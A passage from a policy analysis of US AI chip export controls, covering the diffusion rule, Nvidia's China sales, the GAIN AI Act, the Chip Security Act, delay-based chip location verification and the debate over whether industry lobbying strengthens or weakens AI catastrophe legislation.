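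The diffusion rule came closer to a catastrophe provision than any other chip control. Its stated reasons included the danger that advanced models would help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, and it required a licence to export the unpublished weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its cap of 50,000 H100s still allowed a training run of that size in about two months. The cap would have mattered more for the much larger runs that leading developers were planning.

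Nvidia objected the same day. Its vice-president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule misguided and said it would do nothing for American security, would cover technology already found in gaming computers and would push other countries towards rival suppliers. The Semiconductor Industry Association also opposed it. In February, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to lift the caps on countries such as India, Switzerland and Israel, where Microsoft wanted to build data centres.

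Anthropic supported the rule in April but suggested tightening it by lowering the limit on purchases without a licence, and loosening it by giving larger allowances to countries with secure data centres. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. Nobody can therefore say whether the rule would have pushed buyers towards China, as its opponents predicted.

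### Bans and licences for sales to China

Nvidia had meanwhile kept designing weaker chips to stay within the limits on exports to China. The H20 was the third attempt, after officials tightened the limits in 2023 to cover its predecessors. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly on stock it could no longer sell. Huang said the next month that the controls had failed, because Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% while Chinese rivals gained.

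In July, after Huang had met President Trump, the administration said it would grant the licences. News emerged in August that the government would take 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump also allowed sales of the H200, in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power by the government's measure. Nvidia applauded the decision. Rules issued in January 2026 let officials approve H200 sales case by case and limited the volume to half of what American customers had bought.

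These payments are the best evidence for the rival view, because a share of the revenue does not make a Chinese model safer and gives the Treasury a reason to approve more sales. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that documents show the administration approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies. However, Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence by December 2026.

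### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Warren proposed the GAIN AI Act. The bill would have let chipmakers export advanced chips to China and other countries of concern only after certifying that American customers had had the first chance to buy them. The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defence bill that October.

The Act gave American buyers priority over Chinese buyers but set no fixed limit on exports. If Nvidia could make 100,000 of a chip and American buyers wanted 120,000, none could go to China. If they wanted 60,000, the other 40,000 could go to China, provided the government licensed the sale. As catastrophe policy, the Act was weaker than a ban because it would have stopped limiting Chinese developers as soon as supply caught up with American demand.

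Nvidia argued that the Act would restrict competition worldwide to solve a problem that did not exist, because the company never deprived American customers to serve others. Huang told reporters in December that the Act would hurt the United States even more than the diffusion rule. The White House also opposed the Act, and the final defence bill left it out. Banks later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. Lobbying disclosures cannot confirm that figure for a single bill.

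### The remote access rule and Nvidia's change of tone

Earlier limits on selling American chips to China still let Chinese companies rent them in other countries. Scott cited reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes this remote access as a loophole. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close it with a new rule restricting such access.

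When the rule came, Huang had already left his post that month after reports of an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that may have sold such access to Chinese firms. The reports also linked her to Chinese intelligence. Huang says he did not believe she was a spy or that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He returned after Trump vouched for him, but by then Speaker Mike Johnson had described a growing consensus in Congress for limiting chip exports to China, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

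On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would apply the new rule worldwide and that it supported a law to give the rule a firm legal basis. That support matters because lawyers disagree about whether export law, which was written for goods that cross borders, covers rented computing power. The support could also reduce Nvidia's sales. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, notes the consequences for Nvidia's partners in Malaysia and Singapore.

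In the same statement, Nvidia said it had "always supported first and best access" to leading chips for American and allied customers. This seems inconsistent with its fight against Banks's bill, but Nvidia could argue that it favoured the practice and opposed only a law enforcing it, much as several developers promised to test their models and then opposed SB 1047. Nvidia expressed confidence in Congress and the administration to limit how many chips China should get, but proposed no limits itself. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), his written testimony of 3 December, similarly said that the government sets policy and Nvidia complies. Neither document endorsed a particular bill.

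Two months earlier, Nvidia seems to have been less deferential. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported on 30 September that the two chipmakers were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the new defence bill. The report comes from a minor outlet, but it fits with CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, which found that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had helped direct a campaign of nearly $10.5 million at the Semiconductor Industry Association to preserve sales to China. If both reports are right, Nvidia probably changed what it said in public more because of the scandal than because of any argument.

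### The defence bill in December 2026

Legislators had moved in July to attach three export control measures to the defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. By 10 November the allegations about Huang had made new laws more likely, in the view of Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). On 3 December Scott backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays the news from Politico). Faisal writes that his was the last approval the sponsors needed, and describes the terms:

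- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as capable as Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also covers remote access, and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Their governments would have 150 days to align their own controls.
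- The Chip Security Act would require tracking or inventory checks for exported chips.

The negotiators had already softened the MATCH Act. An earlier version banned the servicing of restricted machines in China outright, while the newer one lets companies such as ASML apply for American permission to do it.

The ban on Blackwell would limit Chinese developers less than it might seem, because officials could still license the H200. An H200 performs about as many operations a second as an H100, so a laboratory with licences for 32,000 H200s could train a model past the 10^26 threshold in three months. It would need more chips and more electricity than an American rival using Blackwell. If Congress used its power to block licences, that might limit Chinese developers more than the ban would.

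As of 4 December the negotiators had not released the full text, and neither chamber had voted on it. The defence bill is almost certain to pass, so adding measures that might fail alone gives them a better chance. Trump could veto it, but Congress overrode his veto of an earlier defence bill in January 2021. During Huang's hearing, Trump posted that the inquiry into Nvidia should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be free to continue if investigators found nothing important, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

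### Nvidia's case for selling to China

Nvidia argues that chip export controls hurt the United States without holding China back. It says that sales to China keep the country dependent on American technology, that lost revenue weakens American research, and that Chinese chips will fill any gap Nvidia leaves.

Huang told the Senate that America is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". The claim that developers will come to depend on that technology rests largely on CUDA, the software used to program Nvidia's chips. A laboratory with code written for CUDA must rework much of it to switch to Huawei's chips, and each new tool written for CUDA makes switching less attractive. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put the case more crudely in July 2025, saying the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

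American sales cannot make China dependent on American chips if its government refuses to allow it. Beijing was subsidising a domestic chip industry years before the 2022 controls, and in the summer of 2025 officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 just after Washington had agreed to license it. Dependence also gives Washington leverage only if it is willing to stop selling at some point, which Nvidia argued against. Training a model on American chips does not make a reckless laboratory any safer unless the seller makes safety a condition of sale, and the licences issued so far contain no such condition.

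Still, Chinese laboratories depend on Nvidia. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 of Nvidia's H800s, weaker chips designed for the Chinese market. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that year that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. This supports Nvidia's claim that Chinese developers prefer its products, but is also evidence that controls can slow those developers down. Liang's company had an interest in the outcome, though, and his complaint is weaker evidence than a measured delay would be.

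The premise about revenue is plausible in principle, because chipmakers fund research from sales. Nvidia got $17 billion, about 13% of its revenue, from China in its 2025 fiscal year. But in the quarter that ended in October 2025, when Nvidia sold hardly any H20s, its revenue rose 62% from a year earlier to $57 billion. Faisal reports that Nvidia now tells investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. Controls may have made Nvidia's research budget smaller than it could have been, but the company still has plenty of money for it.

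Whether Nvidia loses revenue depends on supply. If it can sell every chip it makes, it can sell the chips withheld from China to other buyers and loses little. But each chip it sells to China is then one that an American customer does not get, which was the concern behind the GAIN AI Act. If Nvidia has chips to spare, it loses revenue when it cannot sell to China, and American customers lose nothing when it can. Huang said when announcing those October results that cloud chips were "sold out", which favours the Act's supporters, at least for that period. The answer could differ for older chips, although making them uses some of the same memory and factory capacity as making newer ones.

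Chinese chips have filled only part of the gap left by export controls. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Commerce Department's export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work, though China has plenty of electricity. But Kessler had an interest in defending the controls, and his estimate covered only 2025, so Huawei may make many more chips now.

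Huawei's chips can train large models. In 2025 its researchers described using about 6,000 of them to train Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters. In August of that year, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia for training after repeated technical failures. Huawei's main problems are therefore likely to be quantity and reliability, both of which it can improve with time and money.

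Nvidia's strongest argument is that, over the longer term, a ban gives Huawei a large home market with no foreign competitor, and the revenue from it pays for better chips. The MATCH Act partly addresses this, since a company that cannot get chipmaking machines cannot easily turn revenue into chips. If China catches up anyway, the controls will have delayed it by some years, and their value for catastrophe policy would depend on whether anyone used that time to make AI safer.

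### Chipmakers and chip buyers

Companies that sell or buy chips have mostly taken positions that suit their businesses. Microsoft publicly supported the GAIN AI Act in November 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff that it also supported the act.

| Company | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Opposed the diffusion rule and the GAIN AI Act; since November 2026 leaves the limits to the government | More customers for its chips |
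| AMD | Lobbied to soften the 2026 defence bill, according to Mills | More customers for its chips |
| Microsoft | Opposed the diffusion rule's caps; supported the GAIN AI Act | Data centres abroad, and earlier delivery of chips |
| Amazon | Reportedly supported the GAIN AI Act in private | Earlier delivery; it also designs its own AI chips |
| Anthropic | Supported the diffusion rule, with changes, and the GAIN AI Act | More chips for itself and fewer for Chinese competitors |

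Microsoft opposed a control that would have limited where it could build and supported one that would have given it priority for chips. Its interests explain both positions more easily than a general view about China or catastrophes would.

Anthropic's case is less clear. Chip controls slow its Chinese rivals and cost it nothing directly, so its support for them is weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe than its support for limits on its own training. Amodei has also argued for the controls partly on grounds of national power, writing in January 2025 that they could decide whether China matches the United States in AI. But Anthropic has taken a risk by antagonising its supplier Nvidia, which agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in the company. In January 2026 Amodei still compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

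### "Doomers"

Nvidia has often treated its opponents as people frightened by science fiction. During the debate over the GAIN AI Act in September 2025, it said that the diffusion rule had rested on "doomer science fiction", using a mocking word for someone who expects AI to end in disaster. It also accused pundits of giving Congress false information about chip supply. In January 2026, Huang said on the *No Priors* podcast that respected people had done damage with end-of-the-world stories, and that companies asking governments for more regulation had a deep conflict of interest.

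Huang had a more personal dispute with Amodei. In June 2025 Huang said that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. The next month Amodei denied ever saying anything like that and called the claim an outrageous lie. He said that being called a doomer made him angry because his father had died of a disease that became far more treatable a few years later, so he understood the value of faster science.

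Huang was right that Anthropic has a conflict of interest, but Nvidia has one too, because it wants to sell the chips. Calling the other side doomers also doesn't answer most of its arguments. Banks and Warren argued for the GAIN AI Act on grounds of supply and national security, and Microsoft supported it because it wanted chips. A legislator who thinks an AI catastrophe is impossible could still vote for the bill. Nvidia itself has not always dismissed the danger, since it signed the Seoul commitments on severe risks.

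## Chip location verification

A ban on selling chips to China achieves little if a buyer in Malaysia can send them on to China. On a trip to Taiwan in 2025, Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

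Chip location verification is a technical check that an exported AI chip is at or near the location its owner reports. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress since May 2025, would require exporters to use such a check or an alternative, such as inspections. The semiconductor trade associations have opposed the bill. Nvidia has never endorsed it, but now plans to require location checks from some of its customers.

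### How the chips get to China

Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) told Transformer that smugglers usually buy the chips legally through a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia, relabel them and ship them to China. The shell company then disappears. A shipment can be a handful of chips or 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

Estimates of total chip smuggling are rough, because successful smugglers leave few records. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for it, gives a figure of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. The Financial Times found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, a rate of $4 billion a year. If the 140,000 chips were all H100s in one place, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations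 in about three weeks. Smuggled chips are probably far more scattered, but a tenth of them could still complete the same run in about seven months.

Few prosecutions are known, and the cases described here are accusations rather than convictions. Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips bound for DeepSeek. In a March 2026 letter published by Senator Cotton's office, the sponsors of the Senate bill cited the arrest of employees of Super Micro, an American server maker, for alleged sales to China. They also cited a Reuters report in which a US official said that DeepSeek had trained a model on Nvidia's best chip despite the ban.

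Huang's testimony about Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the scandal over his conduct, shows how hard it is even for the manufacturer to find out where its chips are. Computers often sit in boxes at a data centre for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. Nvidia tried to inspect Megaspeed's, but Huang said that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to show it every box, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia then stopped selling to the company. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Justice Department is investigating.

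### Measuring distance by delay

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate a chip, because the signals do not get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
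3. The server checks the signature, which proves that this particular chip replied, and the time that has passed.

Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick reply from a chip proves that it is close. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so the chip can be at most about 100 kilometres away for each millisecond the reply takes. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres.

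Suppose a Malaysian company says its chips are near Kuala Lumpur, where there is a landmark server. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,500 kilometres away, so a signal from the server would take at least 25 milliseconds to reach a chip there and return through fibre. If the reply arrives in 10 milliseconds, the chip is not in Shenzhen.

Real networks are slower than this because cables don't run straight, equipment along the route delays messages, and the chip needs time to sign. These delays make the chip look further away than it is. A message takes 2 milliseconds to reach a chip 200 kilometres from the server and return, but if the network and the signing add 8 more, the server can conclude only that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. An honest owner can therefore look suspicious, though delay can't make a smuggled chip look closer than it is. Operators can reduce the error by repeating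 the test and keeping the fastest reply, or by putting servers nearer to the chips.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimates about 50. A signal travels 20 miles (32 kilometres) and back in only a third of a millisecond, so 20-mile accuracy requires a nearby server and very little unexplained delay.

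A smuggler would find it difficult to cheat the test. The chip cannot prepare its answer before it receives the random number, and relaying the message to China and back takes time. But someone who extracted the secret key from a chip could install it in another device near the server. A smuggler could also use a radio link, since radio waves travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. To allow for this, the server would have to treat a 10-millisecond reply as proof that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres rather than 1,000, which would still rule out Shenzhen.

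The method has more basic limits:

- A chip that is switched off, disconnected or still in its box does not reply, and its silence could mean theft or a power cut.
- The result is a circle, which may cross a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a 2-millisecond reply to a server there would not prove that a chip is in Vietnam.
- The test gives no information about who is using the chip. A Chinese developer that rents computing power in Malaysia would pass it every time.

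### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025. The sponsors of a matching House bill included Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. The proposal has changed a good deal since then, and the most detailed recent version is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he filed in June for inclusion in the annual defence bill.

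This version covers advanced AI chips already under export control, and computers containing them, if the maker designed or marketed them for data centres. It excludes ordinary processors, network switches and any chips in the United States. Chips already installed abroad would need a security mechanism only if their owner later re-exported them or transferred them within the country.

The Commerce Department could accept any of several mechanisms: the delay test, periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's site, or periodic statements by a company that it can account for every chip, if the company is based in the US or the department considers it reliable. The department could also approve other methods and set different requirements for different regions and buyers. The press calls the bill a chip-tracking bill, which is only partly accurate because the department could rely on inspections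 instead.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random. If a company knows when inspectors will arrive, it can move the evidence beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits. Rehman has no legal training, but Nvidia's experience at Megaspeed supports the point.

The table shows how three provisions changed.

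| | As introduced, May 2025 | Amendment, August 2025 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for exporters to have a mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year, following a study |
| Type of mechanism | Location verification | One that permits location verification | Delay test, inspections, company statements or another method |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory for exporters | Compulsory for licence holders | At the department's discretion |

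Under the June text, the department "may" require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there is evidence of tampering. Companies would first have a reasonable time to repair the fault. This grace period is sensible. If exporters checked a million chips a month and one in a thousand did not respond because of a broken cable or a power cut, there would be 1,000 cases a month. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to require the equivalent of only ten more government employees. But a report of tampering is worth having even if most alarms are false, so letting the department choose whether to require it dilutes the bill.

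The March version also required mechanisms that work "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June version requires them only to the extent consistent with recommendations that the department itself will write. A commerce secretary who wanted more chip sales could recommend very little. The secretary could also waive the requirements on grounds that include an undue burden on American competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

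Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. The order of events is consistent with this. In July 2025 the association, TechNet and others asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a technical review before any legislation. The June text puts a study before the requirement rather than before the legislation, so the industry got part of what it wanted. No public record shows who asked for the reports to become optional.

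### Progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill the same month. The unanimous vote suggests that the association had not persuaded either party, though members may have found the softened text easier to support than the original.

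By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, to which sponsors hoped to attach the Act, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said on 30 November that the final version should keep advanced technology from China, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The final text was still unpublished in early December. Whether it makes reporting compulsory will matter more than whether it includes the Act by name.

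### Backdoors and kill switches

In August 2025, after Chinese officials questioned the security of its chips, Nvidia said the chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A backdoor is a hidden way into a device, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. Nvidia argued that either would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

Nvidia is right that kill switches are dangerous. An attacker who stole the means to disable exported chips could shut down data centres around the world, and so could a government in a trade dispute. A location check does not let anyone disable a chip. It produces a distance, and a person then decides whether to investigate. A faulty kill switch could stop a hospital's computers, while a faulty location check would lead to an unnecessary inspection for the chip's owner.

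The company had some reason to connect the two, because Foster's original plan did. Before the bill's introduction he told Reuters that he wanted regulators both to track chips and to prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The bill dropped the second part. The June text says that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or one that meaningfully undermines its cybersecurity. (Geofencing here means that a chip works only in approved places.)

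The Center for AI Safety Action Fund overstates the bill when it says that it "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. A clause saying that a law does not direct an official to do something is weaker than a ban on doing it. The June text also lets the department require "enhanced" mechanisms after later studies, which must look at ways to prevent unauthorised use. Congress could fully answer Nvidia's objection by rewriting the clause as a prohibition, without weakening location checks.

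Even without a backdoor, any added software could contain a flaw. The delay test requires less new software than it otherwise would, because modern Nvidia chips can already prove their identity to a remote server, a feature customers use to confirm that nobody has tampered with their systems. The remaining risk is a reason for outside security testing before a wide release. It is much smaller than the risk from the Clipper chip, a 1990s device to which some critics have compared the bill, because a location check reads no data. The Clipper chip contained keys that let the US government read encrypted messages.

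### Foreign buyers' trust

Buyers may distrust an American tracking law regardless of how the technology works. The trade association ITI warned that Chinese chipmakers would advertise their products as "tracking-free", and its September 2025 letter asked Congress to support a study instead (ITI, 2025). DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations, but argues that a government mandate would make American technology look controlled by Washington.

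The bill's supporters reply that the location data would stay with companies unless there was evidence of a problem. This isn't true of the June text, which lets the Commerce Department verify the location of any exported chip and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. A foreign bank or ministry could reasonably dislike that, even if nobody can see what its chips are computing.

Nobody has published a measurement of how many sales this would cost. Huawei's limited output restricts how many foreign buyers could switch to its chips. Verification might also increase sales, because a government that can check where chips are has less reason to restrict exports to countries such as Malaysia. However, the bill would require the department only to consider recommending looser rules for chips with security mechanisms.

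### Cost

The delay test looks cheap. IAPS researchers estimated that the software update might cost less than $1 million. They also estimated that worldwide coverage would require 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher total is about 0.25% of the value of the chips that smugglers may have taken to China in 2024. Using ordinary Google cloud servers, as a demonstration on H100s did, could reduce the cost further.

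These estimates come from supporters of verification and leave out the cost of staff to follow up failed checks. Inspections would also cost more than software. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to cost the government $12 million by 2031 and to cost companies less than $214 million a year, the federal threshold for an expensive mandate. But the office does not treat conditions for getting an export licence as mandates, so its estimate for companies excludes most of what exporters would spend on the mechanisms.

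### Is the technology ready?

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia, one of its members, seems to have disagreed in private. Foster says Nvidia representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this" during technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, and Foster sponsors the bill. But he is a physicist who has designed chips, so he is unlikely to have misunderstood the answer.

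Nvidia's products support his account. In 2025 it introduced software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that uses network delay and data about the server to estimate a chip's location. The software was optional at launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. Nvidia says it covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips by November 2026. Google reportedly tracks its own AI chips too, though this is easier for a company that owns the buildings they are in.

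Calling location verification "infeasible" is therefore hard to defend, but calling it "untested" is partly fair. Customers who choose to install Nvidia's software have no reason to fake their chips' location, so evidence that it works for them does not show how it would perform against a smuggler with skilled engineers and $100 million of chips to hide. In 2025 the trade associations went further and wanted proof that verification works at a global scale before Congress required it. That proof would have been nearly impossible to supply without a requirement. A better test would be to pay independent teams to try to fool the system on a few thousand chips, which could be done during the year the bill allows.

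The associations also objected that some data centres have no outside network connection, so no server could reach their chips. The bill covers those data centres through inspections and company statements. The associations' members were concerned that changing a chip's design takes two or three years, but this applies less to the June text, which does not direct the department to require physical changes to hardware.

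In June 2026 six companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology wrote to congressional leaders to support the bill. They argued that it would close gaps in export controls and make American chipmakers more competitive, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports*, which draws on an NBC News report. Their experience makes them useful sources on whether tracking works, but a law that requires companies to account for exported chips could also bring them customers. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) had urged Congress in February to pass the bill, and GeoComply sells location checks. Because the chipmakers' associations and the tracking companies both took the side that suited their members' businesses, working demonstrations are better evidence of whether tracking works than either group's letter.

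### Nvidia's own requirement

In its 30 November 2026 statement backing the remote access rule, Nvidia also announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. Those outside the country will use the software to show the Commerce Department's auditors where their chips are. Nvidia gave no start date.

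The announcement weakens the claim that foreign customers will not accept location checks, since Nvidia is willing to impose them on some of its fastest-growing customers. Nvidia could still argue, as DQIndia does, that buyers will tolerate a condition from their supplier more readily than one from Washington, but the data from the checks is meant for government audits in either case.

A company rule is quicker than a law, and Nvidia could enforce it by refusing further sales. But Nvidia could also drop the rule once Congress lost interest, and its announcement set out no penalty for a customer that disables the software and no duty to report such a customer. The rule also does not cover the shell companies and distributors that Grunewald describes, which are not cloud providers and never intend to switch the chips on before sending them to China.

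## Whether industry engagement advances or dilutes catastrophe governance

The Chip Security Act became weaker on its way through Congress, and it came closer to passing. A defender of industry engagement could say the softer text made the bill passable, while a critic could say it made the bill less useful. Both claims are about what would have happened if the companies had stayed away.

Calling an outcome "capture" also depends on such a claim. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use the word only where industry influence caused the bad outcome. Under this definition, a bad amendment that legislators thought of themselves is not capture, even if every company in the industry welcomed it.

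### The case that engagement helps

The argument that companies advance catastrophe governance by engaging with it has three premises:

1. Developers know things that legislators need and lack.
2. A bill is more likely to pass if developers support it.
3. The laws that result are stronger than what would otherwise exist.

Developers have useful knowledge. Anthropic told California's legislators in 2024 that it had found its safety policy ambiguous when first applying it to a product, something only a company that had tried to follow such a policy could have known.

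But a company can keep what it knows to itself or share only the convenient part. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists this gap in knowledge among the reasons AI regulation is prone to capture, because officials seek expertise from companies with a stake in the answer. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from government, universities and civil society in early 2024. In nine of the interviews, experts named information management as a channel of industry influence. One example was OpenAI disclosing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

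Companies are supposed to supply government with knowledge, and their formal comments are one place to look for it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and counted the sources each comment cited. In comments of equal length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did, universities 2.4 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Trade associations especially favored legal sources. Tran and colleagues conclude that the comments give little support to the idea that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical information.

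The study is also some evidence against the premise that companies bring knowledge nobody else has. But a count of citations can easily miss that knowledge, because a developer that describes an unpublished test of its own model has nothing to cite. Tran and colleagues also left out reports that commenters had attached to their submissions, and most of the proposals were probably not about catastrophes.

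Legislators can get some of the same knowledge without relying on a company's goodwill, by asking former employees or CAISI's testers, or by requiring companies to disclose it. Developers' expertise is a good reason to listen to them, but it does not oblige legislators to accept their amendments.

### How support could help a bill pass

Political scientists disagree about how lobbying works, so it is not obvious that a developer's support helps a bill. Some argue that interest groups trade campaign money for votes, and others that they persuade undecided legislators with information. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that neither theory explains why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them.

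They also doubt that vote buying is common, because the prices look so low that almost anybody could buy a vote. One study they discuss found that farm groups influenced votes by giving only $180 more during the debate on a 1985 farm bill, and $130 more in 1990.

Hall and Deardorff propose instead that lobbyists subsidise the work of legislators who already agree with them. Legislators care about more subjects than they have the time and staff to work on. Suppose a senator's office can spare ten hours a week for an AI bill, and a friendly company's lawyers contribute another twenty by drafting clauses, finding witnesses and counting votes. The bill then gets three times as much work without any change in the senator's opinion.

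If this is right, a developer's endorsement matters more for the work that comes with it than for the opponents it converts. But trade associations can do the same work for legislators who want to stop or narrow a bill, and several opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53. Hall and Deardorff also wrote before super PACs existed. An $8 million campaign against one legislator is much larger than a $180 donation, and it could influence legislators who are not allied with either side.

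Votes in California and New York offer little evidence that developers' support helps catastrophe bills pass the legislature. California's Senate passed SB 1047 and SB 53 by almost the same margin, although OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the first and Anthropic endorsed the second. New York's legislature passed the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act even though industry groups had tried to stop it. If developers' support made a difference in these two states, it probably influenced the governors rather than the legislators.

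It is easy to defend the claim that the resulting laws are stronger than what would otherwise exist if the alternative is no law. Without SB 53, a large developer would have no obligation to California if it abandoned its safety framework. In New York, the alternative may have been better, because the legislature had already passed a stricter bill that Governor Hochul could have signed. A modest law may also delay a stronger one if voters and legislators conclude that they have dealt with the problem, as the experiments on voluntary environmental programmes suggest.

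### The case that it dilutes

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Companies or their associations asked legislators to remove the most protective provisions.
2. Legislators removed them because of those requests.
3. A stronger law could have passed and would have worked.

Good evidence shows that companies asked for some of the most important cuts. In its 2024 letter, Anthropic asked for narrower enforcement in cases where no harm had yet occurred, and CalChamber's coalition asked for several of the changes that later weakened SB 53. But no public request explains the removal of SB 53's audits, arguably the largest cut.

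The companies also differed in what they wanted. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) closely read 45 of the comments that the White House received on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, including 16 from large technology companies, and used a language model to sort all 10,068 by outlook. The companies mostly favoured light regulation. Anthropic was the notable exception on safety, writing that if AI systems proved to pose critical national security risks, developers like itself "should be required to test their systems". IBM preferred voluntary assessments to compulsory outside audits.

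The close reading is more useful here than the automatic sorting. The two language models that Carvão and colleagues compared agreed on a comment's outlook only about 85% of the time. Under the instructions, every trade association also counted as civil society, so the totals for that group include some of the industry's main lobbyists.

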